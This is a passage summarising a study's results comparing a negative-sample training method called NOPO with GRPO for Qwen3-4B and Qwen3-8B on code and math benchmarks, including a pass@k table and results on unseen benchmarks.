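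NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average over the five benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 44.9% before training, 48.3% with GRPO and 52.1% with NOPO. These figures are pass@16, so a problem counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right according to the full tests or the known solution. With a single attempt, GRPO was better on both benchmarks for which Xu and colleagues report it:

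| Training of Qwen3-4B | CodeContests: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Negatives, with positives at weight 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

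NOPO hardly changed the quality of a single answer, but it helped the model solve many more problems at least once when given many attempts. Part of this gain would be hard to use, because a user who has only the public tests can't always tell which of 16 programs is right. For someone who wants one answer, GRPO was the better choice, even with a verifier that accepted many wrong programs.

The main experiments trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the incomplete checks. NOPO still did best on code benchmarks that the model had not trained on. After training on CodeContests with NOPO, the model's average pass@16 on three other benchmarks was 29.5%, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% with GRPO.

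NOPO also depends on a check that finds most errors. On OlympiadBench, where the models caught only 9% to 13% of their own wrong answers, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points lower with Qwen3-8B.
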